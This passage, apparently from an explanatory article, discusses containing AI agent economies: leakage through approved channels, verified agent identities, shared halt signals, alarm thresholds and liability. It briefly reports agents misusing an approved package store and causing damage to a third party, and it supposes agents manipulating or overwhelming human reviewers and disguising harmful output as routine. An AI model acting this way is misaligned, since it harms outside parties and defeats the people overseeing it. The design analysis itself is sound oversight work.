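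The researchers also raise a more basic objection to their own design, the leakage problem. A market is useful only if its products reach the outside world, but every channel out could also carry something harmful. The package store that OpenAI's agents misused, for example, was an approved channel. Human review may not solve this, because capable agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If agents produced 10,000 items a day and each took three minutes to check, the market would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. Letting routine items through unchecked would reduce the work, but agents could then disguise harmful items as routine.

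The proposal is still a design, and Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes, beginning with narrow uses that are easy to control. Some related systems exist or are being built. Project Logos, the central banks' artificial market, is for research and is not a working economy for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues describe, launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase, which provides some of the identification the design requires, but it operates in the real economy without insulation.

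### What a shared breaker needs

Blocking one agent achieves little if its owner can start another under a new name. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create. According to Reid and colleagues, technical standards exist for credentials that would show this link, but no widely trusted body issues them.

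Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Short-lived credentials help, since a blocked agent can use a one-hour credential for at most another hour. But an agent on a week-long job would need 168 of them, and any failed renewal could interrupt its work. Credentials also would not identify an intruder that chose not to show one, so organisations would still have to treat unidentified agents as untrusted.

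The members of a federation also need an incident signal that means the same thing to all of them. One company might take "suspend" to mean an immediate stop, while another lets its agents finish their current orders. A useful signal would name the agent and its owner, state what to cut and for how long, and carry a digital signature so that attackers could not forge it. Reid and colleagues suggest that members agree to report incidents and plan their joint response in advance.

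Someone must then have the authority to act on the signal. Suppose ten companies share a marketplace, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If any one of them can halt trading, false alarms will halt it on about 10% of days. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.4%. But if each company has a 30% chance of noticing a real incident, requiring two alarms also reduces the chance of halting trading during one from 97% to 85%. These figures assume the companies' alarms are independent. A compromise would let any member start a ten-minute pause and require a second member to extend it.

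Liability affects whether anyone uses that authority. Suppose the marketplace handles $6 million of orders an hour and a false trip stops it for twenty minutes. That delays $2 million of orders, and if buyers abandon 5% of them, sellers lose $100,000 in sales. Members might hesitate to report a real danger if they had to pay for such losses, but without any penalty, a member might halt trading to hurt a competitor. The rules could protect members that act in good faith, cover losses from a common fund and penalize deliberate misuse.

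Failing to stop an agent can also cause harm, and that harm may fall on another organisation. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, when stopping it would have disrupted OpenAI's own research. Much of the later damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision. Making an agent's owner liable for such damage would give the owner a stronger reason to stop the agent early.

Little of this was compulsory in 2026. In August, Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to create a halt that works across platforms, or had taken on issuing identities to agents. It was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires records of the chain of agents' actions, which help investigators trace a failure afterwards but do not stop it. In finance, RTS 6 and SEC Rule 15c3-5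 require firms to control the orders that pass through their own systems, but give them no power over other firms' agents. Companies that connect their agents therefore have to settle by contract who may halt them, for how long and at whose expense.
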